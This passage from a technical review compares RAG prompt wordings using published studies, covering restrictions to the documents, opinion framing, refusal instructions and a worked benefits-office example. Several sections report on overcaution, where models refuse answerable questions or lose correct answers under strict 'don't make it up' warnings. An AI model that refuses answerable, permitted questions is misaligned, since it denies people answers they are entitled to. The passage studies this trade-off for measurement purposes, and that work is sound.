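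*PrismRAG* (2025) comes closer to providing the missing measurement because it counted refusals separately. It compared several versions of a step-by-step prompt, including two that differed in whether the steps stressed saying "I don't know" when the information was insufficient. Both versions also had a similar instruction before the steps.

| Result | Without the emphasis | With the emphasis |
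|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.2% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers | 18.7% | 15.5% |
| Refusals | 12.1% | 21.4% |

*PrismRAG* calls the wrong answers "hallucination", which here seems to mean factually false and not merely unsupported. For every wrong answer the emphasis prevented, the model also lost about two correct ones. A similar tradeoff in RAGBench would explain why GPT-4o's hallucination and completeness both fell.

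GPT-4o's hallucination rate with dense retrieval fits the explanation less well. RAGBench's judge accepts statements that information is missing, so many whole refusals should have lowered the rate, but it didn't fall. Perhaps the refusals replaced answers that would have been faithful anyway. The judge may also have marked some refusals as unsupported because the documents did contain the answer.

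It is also unclear why the chain-of-thought prompt restored completeness. GPT-4o may have refused less often after working through the passages, or it may have refused just as often but quoted relevant sentences first. If an answer quotes the sentence containing the 310 euros in its reasoning and then ends with the set refusal, the judge can count that sentence as used. The answer's completeness would rise even though the couple received no direct answer. Reading a few dozen of the answers would show which happened, and this check is worth doing in any similar comparison before crediting the reasoning with the improvement.

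### What 100 questions can show

If a model hallucinates on 4 of 100 questions, the 95 percent interval for its true rate runs from about 1.6 to 9.8 percent. For 8 of 100, it runs from about 4 to 15 percent. These intervals overlap widely, so results from a single retrieval setting are not enough to show that GPT-4o hallucinates less with chain of thought than without it.

Each prompt and model has 400 answers, averaged over four settings that reuse the same 100 questions. These answers may not be independent, because a question that leads a model to invent something with two passages may well do so with four. If all 400 were independent, the intervals would narrow to about 2.3 to 6.1 percent with chain of thought and 5.7 to 11.1 percent without. The true precision is between that of 100 and 400 independent answers.

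Reusing the questions helps because the tester can make a paired comparison, counting the questions whose verdict changed from one prompt to the other. With two TF-IDF passages, GPT-4o hallucinated on 8 questions with the refusal prompt and 4 with chain of thought. The results table doesn't show which questions these were. At best, for chain of thought, the 4 are among the 8, so four verdicts improved and none got worse. Even then, if the prompts were equally good, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

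When the prompt added reasoning, GPT-4o's rate fell in all four settings and GPT-3.5's rose in all four, which is stronger evidence than this single setting provides. Because the settings share the same questions, these aren't four independent confirmations. Both effects are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

The larger differences are more reliable. With two TF-IDF passages, hallucinated answers fell from 29 to 8, a drop that would be very unlikely by chance even if no question failed under both prompts.

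### The low rates depend on the judge

The judge's errors also make the low hallucination rates less reliable. GPT-4 had a false-alarm rate of about 7 percent when judging the Jeep manual answers. At that rate, a model that never hallucinated would score about 7 percent. GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 4 percent, so the judge must have raised fewer false alarms on its answers. But false alarms could still account for much of the difference between 4, 5, 8 and 10 percent.

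The judge also misses some hallucinations. If it missed more in long, reasoned answers than in short ones, the chain-of-thought prompt would look better than it is. The prompt could also look worse than it is, because written reasoning contains more sentences that the judge could wrongly flag.

Human labels would help only if the annotators were thorough. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a second annotation of 408 *RAGTruth* examples that raised the number of marked hallucinations from 86 to 865. The case study didn't rely on the original markings, but the tenfold increase shows how many unsupported details a careful first reading can miss.

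### Other documents and newer models

The questions were about general world knowledge, which both models had learned in training. But a model answering questions for a local benefits office is unlikely to know the town's own rules, so its additions would more often be wrong. It is hard to predict from these results whether it would also add less.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company scheduled the case study's version of GPT-3.5-turbo and the first version of GPT-4o to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with the last versions of GPT-4 Turbo, the judge's model family. It plans to shut down the remaining GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. Nobody can now repeat the case study exactly through OpenAI's standard service, but Friel and colleagues published the prompts, so anyone can try them on a current model.

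The prompt can still change faithfulness scores substantially. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, a GPT-5.1 judge scored answers to the same samples from a concise prompt and a more verbose one. Answers from the verbose prompt averaged 0.774 for faithfulness, 0.161 higher than those from the concise prompt, and the gap was stable across collections of different sizes. The two prompts belonged to different parts of the system, so the result doesn't identify which words mattered. It does show that faithfulness scores for answers from different prompts aren't comparable, even when the judge and documents are the same.

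## Telling the model to use only the documents

RAGBench's refusal prompt combined a mild restriction with permission to refuse, so its results can't show what a restriction does by itself. Other studies compare restrictions more directly. Some replace a fact in a passage with a false one and check whether the model repeats it. Others remove the relevant fact and check whether the model supplies one from memory. A wording can make a model follow a passage that conflicts with its training and still not stop it from answering from memory when the passage lacks the fact.

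### The model's own answer competes with the passage

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of one. Both the passage and the training data affect which tokens are likely. If a passage lists a town's rate for a household of two as 310 euros, and the town's rates weren't in the training data, the model has learned no other figure that conflicts with the passage. But if a passage names the wrong performer at a famous concert, training makes the right name more likely, and the answer depends on which influence is stronger.

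In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured this competition with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They asked each question first without a document, to get the model's own answer, and then with a passage containing either the original answer or an altered one. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation was 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 without a document. It answered 30 with the correct passage and 45 when the dose in the passage was changed to 45, but it went back to 20 when the dose was changed to 300.

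The prompt simply told the models to use the retrieved context. When a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, the model followed the passage between 31 percent (Claude Opus) and 63 percent (GPT-3.5) of the time. When the passage was right and the model was wrong, the six models followed the passage 79 to 90 percent of the time. Plausibility probably explains much of the gap between the two cases, because models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own answer.

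Wu and colleagues also measured how confident three of the models were in their own answers, using the average probability of the tokens in each answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra confidence, the model followed the passage 1 to 4.5 points less often, depending on the subject.

At the other extreme, the model has no answer of its own. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three small models passages that didn't conflict with anything the models had learned. The models accepted 94 to 100 percent of these passages without being told to. The benefits office's figure of 310 euros is a fact of this kind, so a model would probably repeat it under almost any prompt wording. Telling the model to use only the documents would matter more if the office's page gave a new national appeal period of 14 days and the model had learned the old period of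 30 days.

### Presenting the passage as someone's opinion

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried presenting the passage as a person's statement and asking the model what that person thinks. They reasoned that people can often answer a factual question from memory, but to report someone's opinion they have to pay attention to what that person says.

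The researchers took questions and Wikipedia passages from a public dataset and replaced the answer in each passage with a random one of the same type, for example swapping one person's name for another's. They kept only the questions the model had answered correctly without a passage. In one altered passage, Bosco replaced Lady Gaga as the star of the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show.

The plain prompt contained this passage and the question "who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51?" The opinion prompt began with "Bob said", put the passage in quotation marks and added "in Bob's opinion" to the question. GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain prompt and "Bosco" to the opinion prompt.

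Zhou and colleagues scored each wording by its memorisation ratio, p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of answers that contain the original answer and p_s is the share that contain the substitute. A model that always followed the passage would score zero. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 had a p_o of 32.1 percent and a p_s of 59.0 percent, so its ratio was 32.1 / 91.1, or 35.2 percent.

| Wording | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
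|---|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| Question ends with "based on the given text" | 16.6% | 26.4% |
| Instruction to read the passage and answer | 17.7% | 20.2% |
| Bob's opinion | 11.0% | 16.4% |
| Bob's opinion with an instruction | 9.1% | 15.1% |

For GPT-3.5, the five words "based on the given text" produced about 70 percent of the total improvement. The opinion wording helped further, but it is awkward for a public service because residents want the office's rules, not Bob's opinion. With unaltered passages, GPT-3.5's answers contained the right answer slightly less often under the combined prompt (90.5 percent) than under the plain one (92.1 percent).

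The paper's headline memorisation ratio of 3.0 percent came from combining the prompt's wording with up to 16 worked examples, each with an altered passage and the matching altered answer. Examples with unaltered passages instead raised the plain prompt's ratio from 35.2 to 53.3 percent. The model could answer many of those examples from memory, so they may have taught it to treat the passage as optional. Sample questions in a prompt should therefore be ones that the model can't answer without the documents.

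### Naming a source without supplying it

"According to" prompting sounds similar, but it aims to make the model quote more of its training data. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, supplied no documents. They added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to a question and scored the answer by the share of its 25-character sequences that appear verbatim in Wikipedia.

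One of the best wordings tested asked for "only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia". On one set of questions, it raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8 to 37.0 percent, while accuracy rose only from 32.9 to 33.9 percent. Asking for information from Reddit lowered the score to 26.5 percent.

So naming a source can bring an answer's wording closer to that source, but this is not evidence that a model will keep to documents in the prompt. If a prompt mentions "the council's policy" and the search returns none of the council's pages, the answer may read more like official policy without being better supported.

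### Strict and loose restrictions

Wu and colleagues also compared a strict and a loose prompt on GPT-4. The strict prompt told the model to adhere absolutely to the passage and added, "Do not rely on your previous knowledge". The loose prompt told it to consider the passage but to "use your reasonable judgment based on what you know" about the subject.

With the loose prompt, GPT-4 followed the passage less often, and the rate fell more steeply as the model's confidence in its own answer rose. This is the behavior the prompt was meant to produce, so the model seems to have interpreted the difference in wording correctly. The comparison appears only in a chart, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

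Stricter wording does not reduce hallucination on every model. Ridder and Schilling compared the LangChain prompt, which has no restriction, with two longer prompts that restrict the model. Mistral 7B hallucinated in 15.0 percent of sentences with the LangChain prompt and in 9.2 and 6.7 percent with the others. But when Llama 2 13B ran at its lowest numerical precision, its rate rose from 16.4 percent with the LangChain prompt to 20.4 percent with one of the longer prompts, which tells the model to "only use the information" in the passages.

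That longer prompt also ends with a reminder to explain when the passages don't contain the answer. Ridder and Schilling count needless refusals as hallucinations, so any increase in hallucinations may come from refusals prompted by the reminder rather than from made-up answers.

### Ten phrasings on three small models

Ho and colleagues compared wordings more broadly. They mainly studied a different method, in which a computer search finds a string of tokens that makes a model follow the passage before it. As a baseline, they wrote ten ordinary instructions and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

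Some of the instructions were plain, such as "Only use the context to answer." Others were more forceful and told the model to ignore what it knew, or to follow the context "even if it is false". The rest gave the passage an invented setting, such as a fictional world, a role-play, a software test with made-up facts or a hypothetical case. Each instruction came between the passage and the question and ended with "Answer with one word only."

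Without any instruction, false passages changed the model's answer 42 to 54 percent of the time, depending on the model. Ho and colleagues then tested instructions only on the passages that had not changed the answer. The table shows how often adding an instruction made the model give the passage's answer.

| Passages and phrasing | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages written around a false fact, worst phrasing | 55.2% | 40.2% | 66.1% |
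| Passages written around a false fact, best phrasing | 96.0% | 68.9% | 99.4% |
| Web text with one name replaced, worst phrasing | 16.4% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Web text with one name replaced, best phrasing | 73.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% |

These rates look high partly because they exclude the false passages that Llama accepted without an instruction, which were about 46 percent of the total. If the worst phrasing got Llama to accept 55 percent of the rest, it would accept roughly 76 percent overall, compared with 98 percent for the best phrasing.

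The gap between the best and worst phrasings is too large to be noise, at least on the written passages, of which each model had 180 to 254. But the ranking changed from model to model. "Answer the question based on the context" came fifth of ten on Llama and last on Gemma. Ho and colleagues also picked the best phrasing after seeing the scores, so someone choosing in advance would usually do worse.

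The lower rates on web text are partly due to how the researchers edited the passages. They replaced a name only where it first appeared, so some passages still contained the true answer further down. A model that gave the true answer may therefore have taken it from the passage. When the true answer no longer appeared anywhere, the best phrasing worked on 85 percent of passages for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral and 77 percent for Gemma.

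### What asking for one word changes

When the prompt didn't ask for a one-word answer, the models often gave the passage's answer and then retracted it. Gemma, for instance, answered that Yerevan was the capital of Munich and added that this was "incorrect in reality". Ho and colleagues counted such answers as failures, and a one-word answer has no room for a retraction.

They put the benefit of the request at 4 to 12 percentage points, but their figures don't agree. Their example for Gemma is a rise of almost 19 points, from 80.6 to 99.4 percent. For Mistral they report 96.1 percent with the request, but the best result in their main table, also with the request, is 68.9 percent. The request probably helps, but by an uncertain amount.

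Asking for a one-word answer may also make a model rely more on the passage, or it may only cut off the model's objection. One passage placed Paris in Asia. With the one-word request, Mistral answered "Asia" under three of the ten phrasings. Without it, only the instruction to follow the context even if it is false still produced that answer. When told to assume that everything in the context was true, with no one-word limit, Mistral replied that Paris was not in Asia.

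For most grounded question answering, a one-word limit would do more harm than good. The couple would learn "310" but not when the office pays, so the answer would be less complete. An objection can also be useful, because it may alert the office to an outdated page. The request makes more sense when software needs a single value, such as a date for a form.

Retractions also complicate scoring. A program that only searched for the passage's answer would have credited 71 to 98 percent of the answers the models gave without any instruction, even though all of those answers rejected the passage. Ho and colleagues therefore had a judge model, Claude Opus 5, read each answer in full. Zhou and colleagues searched for names, so an answer that mentioned Bosco only to reject it would have counted towards both p_o and p_s.

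### When the documents lack the answer

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) point out in *Know Or Not* that altered passages are a rather artificial test. In real use, the search more often returns passages that are close to the subject but don't contain the answer. The benefits office's passages about the heating allowance, which don't mention appeals, are a typical case.

Foo and colleagues created this situation with 331 questions from Singapore government material: 135 on immigration, 112 on pension savings, 55 on driving rules and 29 on health insurance. They stored the material as question-answer pairs. For each question they tested, they removed its pair and supplied either all the remaining pairs or the five closest, so the right response was to abstain.

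They tested one model, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with three system prompts:

- The basic prompt told the model to cite a fact by number, or to write "no citation" if it found no relevant fact. It did not forbid outside knowledge.
- The conservative prompt told the model to rely "strictly on the given context", not to use external knowledge, and to respond "I don't know" if the context had no clear answer.
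- The opinion prompt adapted the idea of Zhou and colleagues. It described the context as someone's beliefs and told the model to answer as that person would.

GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was an abstention. It compared the other responses with the official answers and rated each one fully correct, partly correct or mostly incorrect. The last column of the table combines the fully correct and partly correct ratings.

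| System prompt | Abstained, all other pairs supplied | Abstained, five closest pairs supplied | Correct or partly correct, of answers given with five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 26.6% | 40.2% | 29.8% |
| Conservative | 49.2% | 60.7% | 33.1% |
| Opinion | 32.0% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With five pairs, switching from the basic to the conservative prompt cut mostly incorrect answers from 139 to 87 and correct or partly correct ones from 59 to 43. That is a good trade for a government service, but with the conservative prompt the model still answered 130 of the 331 questions, when the context should not have supported any of those answers.

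With the conservative prompt and five pairs, GPT-4o abstained on 84 percent of the driving questions but only 51 percent of the pension questions. Of the pension answers it gave, 31 percent were at least partly correct. This is discouraging for a benefits office, whose rules are more like pension rules than traffic signs.

The opinion prompt did no better than the basic one when GPT-4o had five pairs. Zhou and colleagues also tried unanswerable questions, but in their test the opinion prompt raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 correctly chose "I don't know" from 30.6 percent with the plain prompt to 83.3 percent. Their questions were multiple choice, with "I don't know" among the options, while GPT-4o had to decide to abstain without seeing that option. The models and the exact wordings differed too, so the earlier gain may not carry over to open questions.

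The conservative prompt combines a restriction with a refusal instruction, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't detect over-refusal, because the fact needed to answer each question was always missing, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

Some answers may also have been better than they look. Foo and colleagues filtered out similar questions so that no other pair would contain the answer, but a filter based on similarity can miss overlap. When they checked GPT-4.1's grades against human labels, it had marked about a quarter of the acceptable answers as mostly incorrect.

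### Forbidding outside knowledge or labelling it

The prompt's writer has to decide whether the model may use outside knowledge. OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1 has one wording that forbids it and a looser one that allows it.

With the looser wording, a reader can't tell which sentences came from the documents. The office could fix this by asking for a label, "Answer from the passages. If general knowledge would help, add it at the end under the heading 'Not from our pages'." The couple would then read about the 310 euros first and find any remark about typical appeal periods under that heading.

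The value of such additions depends on how well the model can answer questions on the subject without the documents, which is easy to check with a sample of the questions. In Wu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o without documents correctly answered 63 percent of the questions about Olympic records but only 9 percent of those about recent news. In Foo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with no context abstained on fewer than 2 percent of the Singapore questions, and only 24 percent of its answers were at least partly correct. Newer models can answer more without documents, but no model's training can include very recent changes, such as a rate that a council changed last month.

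The label must also be accurate. The most harmful mistake would be an appeal deadline from memory that appears among the facts from the office's pages. The "no citation" rule in the basic prompt is a simple label, but Foo and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4o attached it to answers from memory. A test of a labelling prompt should count unsupported statements inside and outside the labelled part separately. Otherwise a faithfulness judge will treat every labelled addition as a hallucination, and the prompt will look worse than it is.

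Letting the model add outside knowledge is a poor choice for the benefits office, even if the model labels it, because a resident may act on a labelled guess as readily as on an official rule. A model restricted to the documents is more likely to repeat their errors, but the office can correct its own pages.

A strict prompt should still allow ordinary inferences. No passage says that a couple is a household of two, so a model that took "only use the documents" literally could refuse to infer it. The conservative prompt allows for this by letting the model combine "directly related facts". The restriction can be short, and Mohammadi tested one that was a single sentence.

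Letting the model add its own knowledge, labelled as such, suits a textbook tutor better, because the model probably knows the subject well and a student can check what it adds against other books.

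## Letting the model say that the documents are insufficient

Telling a model to "answer only from the documents" forbids it to fill gaps from memory, but may leave it with nothing else to write. For example, if a resident asks a benefits office's model for the appeal deadline and the documents don't mention appeals, the instruction rules out a remembered deadline, but the question still calls for one. Also telling the model to say when the documents are insufficient gives it another possible reply. However, some models then give that reply even when the documents contain the answer.

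### What makes context sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025) defines context as sufficient for a question if the information in it allows a plausible answer. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place when the question is about someone's birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so the office could apply the definition to residents' questions as they come in, without knowing the true answers.

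Some cases need further rules:

- The model may combine up to four facts but may not assume a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for Bob's birthplace.
- If a question is ambiguous, the context must settle which meaning applies or answer each of them. A resident who asks only "How much is the allowance?" could be single or part of a couple, and the office's passage covers both.
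- If the context itself is ambiguous, something in it must resolve the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle the country, because there is a Paris in Texas. A further sentence about Ali's train ride from Paris to Marseille does.
- Contradictory context is insufficient, as when one page gives 310 euros, another gives 330, and neither has a date.

Documents can count as sufficient context when they contain a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. For example, an outdated page may still list a figure of 310 euros. An instruction to refuse when information is missing doesn't apply in this case, because the page does contain an answer.

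Joren and colleagues also tested whether software can apply the definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult question-context pairs. Searching the context for the known right answer matched the labels on only 81 percent, partly because a text can contain the right words without answering the question.

### Documents can make a model abstain less

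Models usually decline more questions without documents than with them, as one would expect. Joren and colleagues warn that this can be dangerous, because models may treat any related text as a reason to answer. They report that GPT-4o abstained on 34.4 percent of questions without documents and 31.2 percent with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent.

The fall in Gemini's abstention rate on FreshQA, from 100 percent without documents to 18.6 percent with them, is less alarming than it looks. FreshQA's questions have answers that change over time, so a model without documents has good reason to decline them. About 77 percent of the questions came with sufficient context. A model that answered all of those questions and no others would abstain on about 23 percent, not far from Gemini's rate.

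The paper doesn't identify the dataset behind GPT-4o's figures. It can't be FreshQA if the accuracy figures in the paper's appendix are right. Those imply that GPT-4o answered about 79 percent of FreshQA correctly with documents, so it could have abstained on at most about 21 percent, not 31.2 percent. In any case, a fall of three points is small.

The main prompt told models to answer "using only the provided search results", with a short explanation first, and did not say they could abstain. The rates with documents therefore show how often models declined without being told they could.

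A smaller comparison in the same paper is more useful for writing a refusal instruction. Joren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with and without documents on two sets of questions that often require combining several facts. The prompts they published for Mistral allowed the model to answer "I don't know" with or without documents, and the Llama prompts presumably did too. "Wrong" in the table means factually wrong.

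| Model and questions | Abstained, without and with documents | Correct, without and with documents | Wrong, without and with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Musique | 76.4%, 53.6% | 2.8%, 19.6% | 20.8%, 26.8% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 57.0%, 40.4% | 18.8%, 36.8% | 24.2%, 22.8% |
| Mistral, Musique | 29.8%, 11.8% | 6.6%, 28.8% | 63.6%, 59.4% |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 7.6%, 9.2% | 32.0%, 46.6% | 60.4%, 44.2% |

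In three of the four rows the models abstained less with documents, and most of that drop was an improvement. Of those three, only Llama on Musique also gave more wrong answers, and its correct answers rose by almost three times as much as its wrong ones.

The problem arises when the documents are insufficient. On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on half of those with insufficient context and answered 40 percent of them wrongly. GPT-4o abstained on 62 percent and answered 15 percent wrongly. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports a higher error rate for Google's open model Gemma, which answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1 percent with insufficient context. The second figure covers only the questions for which the search had failed, and these may be harder, so we can't attribute the whole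 increase to the context.

### One added sentence, with the questions held constant

Setiawan comes closest to testing a refusal instruction by itself. Every prompt that supplied documents told the model to use only those documents, and one version gave no further guidance. An explicit version added a sentence telling the model to set its decision to "abstain" and leave the answer empty if the context didn't contain enough information. A reasoned version asked the model to analyse step by step whether the context was sufficient before deciding.

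Even the version without guidance ended with an output format that required the model to fill in either "answer" or "abstain". Since all the models already had the option to abstain, the experiment measures the effect of explaining when to use it.

The models were small: Phi-4-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Setiawan took 500 questions from Natural Questions, most of which need a single fact, and 500 from HotpotQA, which usually need facts from two passages. Each prompt had room for five passages, and Setiawan filled it in four ways:

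- Supportive context contained only passages with the answer, repeated to fill the five places.
- Degraded context had such passages in three places. The other two held passages that the search had ranked highly but that lacked the answer.
- Missing context consisted of five passages without the answer.
- Misleading context had one passage with a false answer and four with none.

Setiawan made the false passages by replacing the answer in a good passage with another of the same type, so that a passage about the singer Tami Lynn became one about Anne Archer. This worked cleanly for 202 of the Natural Questions and 330 of the HotpotQA questions. The table shows how often each model answered, first without the refusal sentence and then with it. The figures for missing and misleading context cover only those 532 questions.

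| Model and questions | Missing | Supportive | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 26.7%, 1.0% | 89.0%, 56.2% | 81.7%, 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 3.0%, 0.0% | 85.4%, 63.0% | 30.9%, 13.6% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 3.0%, 0.0% | 94.4%, 89.4% | 82.7%, 74.3% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 3.6%, 0.9% | 97.2%, 89.2% | 47.0%, 27.9% |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.0%, 0.0% | 92.0%, 90.8% | 79.2%, 71.3% |
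| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.6%, 0.0% | 92.2%, 87.0% | 27.9%, 19.4% |

When the documents did not contain the answer, the sentence made a large difference only to Phi-4-mini on Natural Questions, where the answer rate fell from 26.7 to 1.0 percent. Every other rate was already below 4 percent without it, so there was little room for improvement.

Those low starting rates are surprising because, in Foo and colleagues' test on Singapore government questions, the much larger GPT-4o answered 39 percent of the questions it should have declined, even though it was explicitly told to say "I don't know." The output format may explain part of the difference, since a model that must write "answer" or "abstain" can't overlook the option to abstain. The questions also differ, and the passages supplied with Setiawan's questions may have been more obviously irrelevant.

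### What the sentence cost when the passages were good

The average answer rate with supportive context fell from 91.7 to 79.3 percent, and Phi-4-mini accounts for about three quarters of that fall. Qwen's rate fell by about one point on Natural Questions and five on HotpotQA.

The prompt turned 378 answers into abstentions. Of these, 173 (45.8 percent) had matched the reference answer exactly. The other 205 had counted as wrong, but 134 of them shared at least one word with the reference, and Setiawan regards these as near misses under a strict scoring rule. Probably more than 45.8 percent of the abstentions therefore replaced a usable answer. GPT-4o's loss of completeness under RAGBench's refusal prompt may have a similar cause.

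Suppose a team gives Phi-4-mini 1,000 questions like those in Natural Questions, and the search fails to find the answer to 300 of them. Going by the table, the added sentence would prevent about 77 invented answers. It would also remove about 230 answers to the other 700 questions. Roughly 105 of those would have been exactly right, if the overall share of removed answers that were exactly right held for Phi-4-mini. With Qwen, the sentence would prevent no invented answers and remove about eight answers.

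Needless refusals were more common when the right passage came with irrelevant ones. In Setiawan's tests of this degraded context, the false-abstention rate averaged 8.7 percent with the sentence allowing the model to say the documents were insufficient, and 2.2 percent without it. With the reasoned version of the sentence, the rate was 11.5 percent. A real search usually returns both relevant and irrelevant passages, so a deployed assistant is more likely to behave as the model did in degraded context.

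### A false passage can satisfy the instruction

Given misleading context, the models answered 58.2 percent of the questions when the prompt lacked the refusal sentence, 41.6 percent when it included the sentence and 37.8 percent when it included the reasoned version. Of the answers they gave despite the refusal sentence, 63 percent repeated the planted falsehood and only 3 percent were right.

Setiawan counts every answer here as a failure. But the refusal instruction applies when the context lacks "enough information", and a passage that names Anne Archer as the singer has enough. The context is also sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that replied "Anne Archer" therefore obeyed both the restriction and the refusal instruction.

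Some of the apparent caution was a general tendency to answer less often. Phi-4-mini answered least often from misleading passages, but it also answered least often from supportive ones. On Natural Questions with the refusal sentence, its answer rate with misleading passages was 77 percent of its rate with supportive ones, close to Qwen's 79 percent and Llama's 83 percent.

All three models resisted better on HotpotQA, where a false name often breaks the connection between two facts. Setiawan suggests that the models may detect the break without knowing which fact is wrong. An outdated benefits page has no such break, because the text is still coherent and only the number is wrong.

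### "Don't make it up" in a very long text

Setiawan's prompts contained five short passages. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested a stricter instruction on contexts of up to a million tokens. They inserted invented facts about the characters into Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, a long sequence of novels and stories. The models could not have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer had to come from the text or from a lucky guess.

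Each quiz had 30 questions. Some could be answered with a fact stated in the text, some required an inference from the facts, and some had no answer in the text. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili varied the length of the text in ten steps, up to each model's limit, by summarising parts of it. They also placed the facts at ten depths.

If the story didn't state something, the standard prompt required the model to give the most logical answer it could infer directly and clearly. The other prompt kept this wording and added a fixed reply, "Not mentioned in the text or story", for information that was neither explicit nor implicit. It then listed any assumption, inference beyond the text or hallucination as "strictly prohibited" and ended with "Don't make it up."

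The table gives the scores without and with these additions. Scores in every row but the last are averaged over all lengths and depths. The last column is the score that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call faithfulness, which here means recognising that the text doesn't contain the answer.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Recognised missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4%, 98.0% | 98.5%, 98.9% | 86.5%, 87.0% |
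| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7%, 78.8% | 58.5%, 58.0% | 83.2%, 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4%, 98.7% | 93.6%, 94.0% | 86.7%, 91.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.4%, 90.3% | 95.8%, 92.1% | 74.1%, 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, full length only | 89.0%, 72.0% | 88.0%, 68.0% | 73.0%, 90.0% |

Gemini and Claude hardly changed. DeepSeek recognised more missing answers and lost almost no correct ones. GPT-5-mini improved most, from 74.1 to 89.8 percent, but gave fewer correct answers about facts that were in the text.

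The warning did more harm to GPT-5-mini as the text got longer. At 272,000 tokens, the model's full capacity, the warning reduced correct answers about stated facts by 17 points, compared with 6 points on average. Its benefit was about the same at that length as on average. A plausible explanation is that facts are harder to find in a long text, and a model under strict orders not to invent anything reports that a fact it can't find isn't there. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss of correct answers a "safety tax".

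Even though the prompt permitted inference, GPT-5-mini's inference score fell by 20 points at full length. Both prompts contained that permission, so the experiment can't show how much worse a ban on all inference would be.

In another test at full length, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scattered ten facts through the text in nine patterns. In two of the patterns, GPT-5-mini got six of the ten stated facts right without the warning and none with it. Its score for recognising missing answers was 100 percent in both cases, but a model would get the same score by writing "Not mentioned" 30 times. Each result comes from a single quiz, and the model wrote all 30 answers in one reply, so the ten wrong answers may reflect one error rather than ten separate ones. A team that sends several questions in one prompt also risks having one error spoil many answers.

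### When the trade is worth making

Whether GPT-5-mini is better with the warning depends on how often the documents lack the answer and how much worse an invented answer is than a needless refusal. Let u be the share of questions that the documents don't answer, g the reduction in invented answers to those questions, and l the loss of correct answers to the others. Suppose one invented answer does as much harm as w needless refusals. The instruction then reduces total harm when

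w × u × g > (1 − u) × l

and it breaks even at u = l / (l + w × g).

For GPT-5-mini, g averages 15.7 points and l averages 6.1 on questions about stated facts. If both errors are equally bad, the warning is worth using when more than 28 percent of questions have no answer in the documents. If an invented appeal deadline is five times as bad as a refusal, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. When the documents fill the model's whole context, the two thresholds are 50 and 17 percent. An office that finds no answer for one question in ten and weighs the errors five to one should therefore use the warning with shorter texts and leave it out when the texts fill the context.

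These figures are specific to GPT-5-mini and Balzac. Repeating the calculation for another setup requires only two prompts, a set of questions sorted by whether the documents answer them, and a value for w, which the office should choose, not the developer.

### Stronger wording mostly moves the cut-off

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that a softer warning would lose fewer correct answers but allow more fabrications, though they didn't test one. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote four system prompts that made models more or less willing to refuse. They tested the prompts on SimpleQA, a set of hard, short factual questions, without supplying any documents.

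The Refusal Index is designed to measure how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, separately from how often it refuses. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and around 0 if its refusals are unrelated to how likely it is to be wrong.

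To estimate how many refused questions a model would have answered correctly, Pan and colleagues first let it answer or refuse, then asked the refused questions again with a prompt that required an answer. The same method works with documents. An office can rerun its refused questions without the refusal instruction and have someone check whether the passages support the new answers.

Pan and colleagues compared the most and least cautious prompts on five models. On their scaled measure of change, refusals rose by 0.98 on average and correct answers fell by 0.80, while the index changed by only 0.07. A more cautious prompt makes a model refuse more questions but leaves their order, from most to least likely to be refused, largely unchanged. The remaining answers are more reliable because the model gives fewer of them, but it eventually refuses questions it would have got right. Gemma 3 12B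 was an exception, as its index rose by 0.42.

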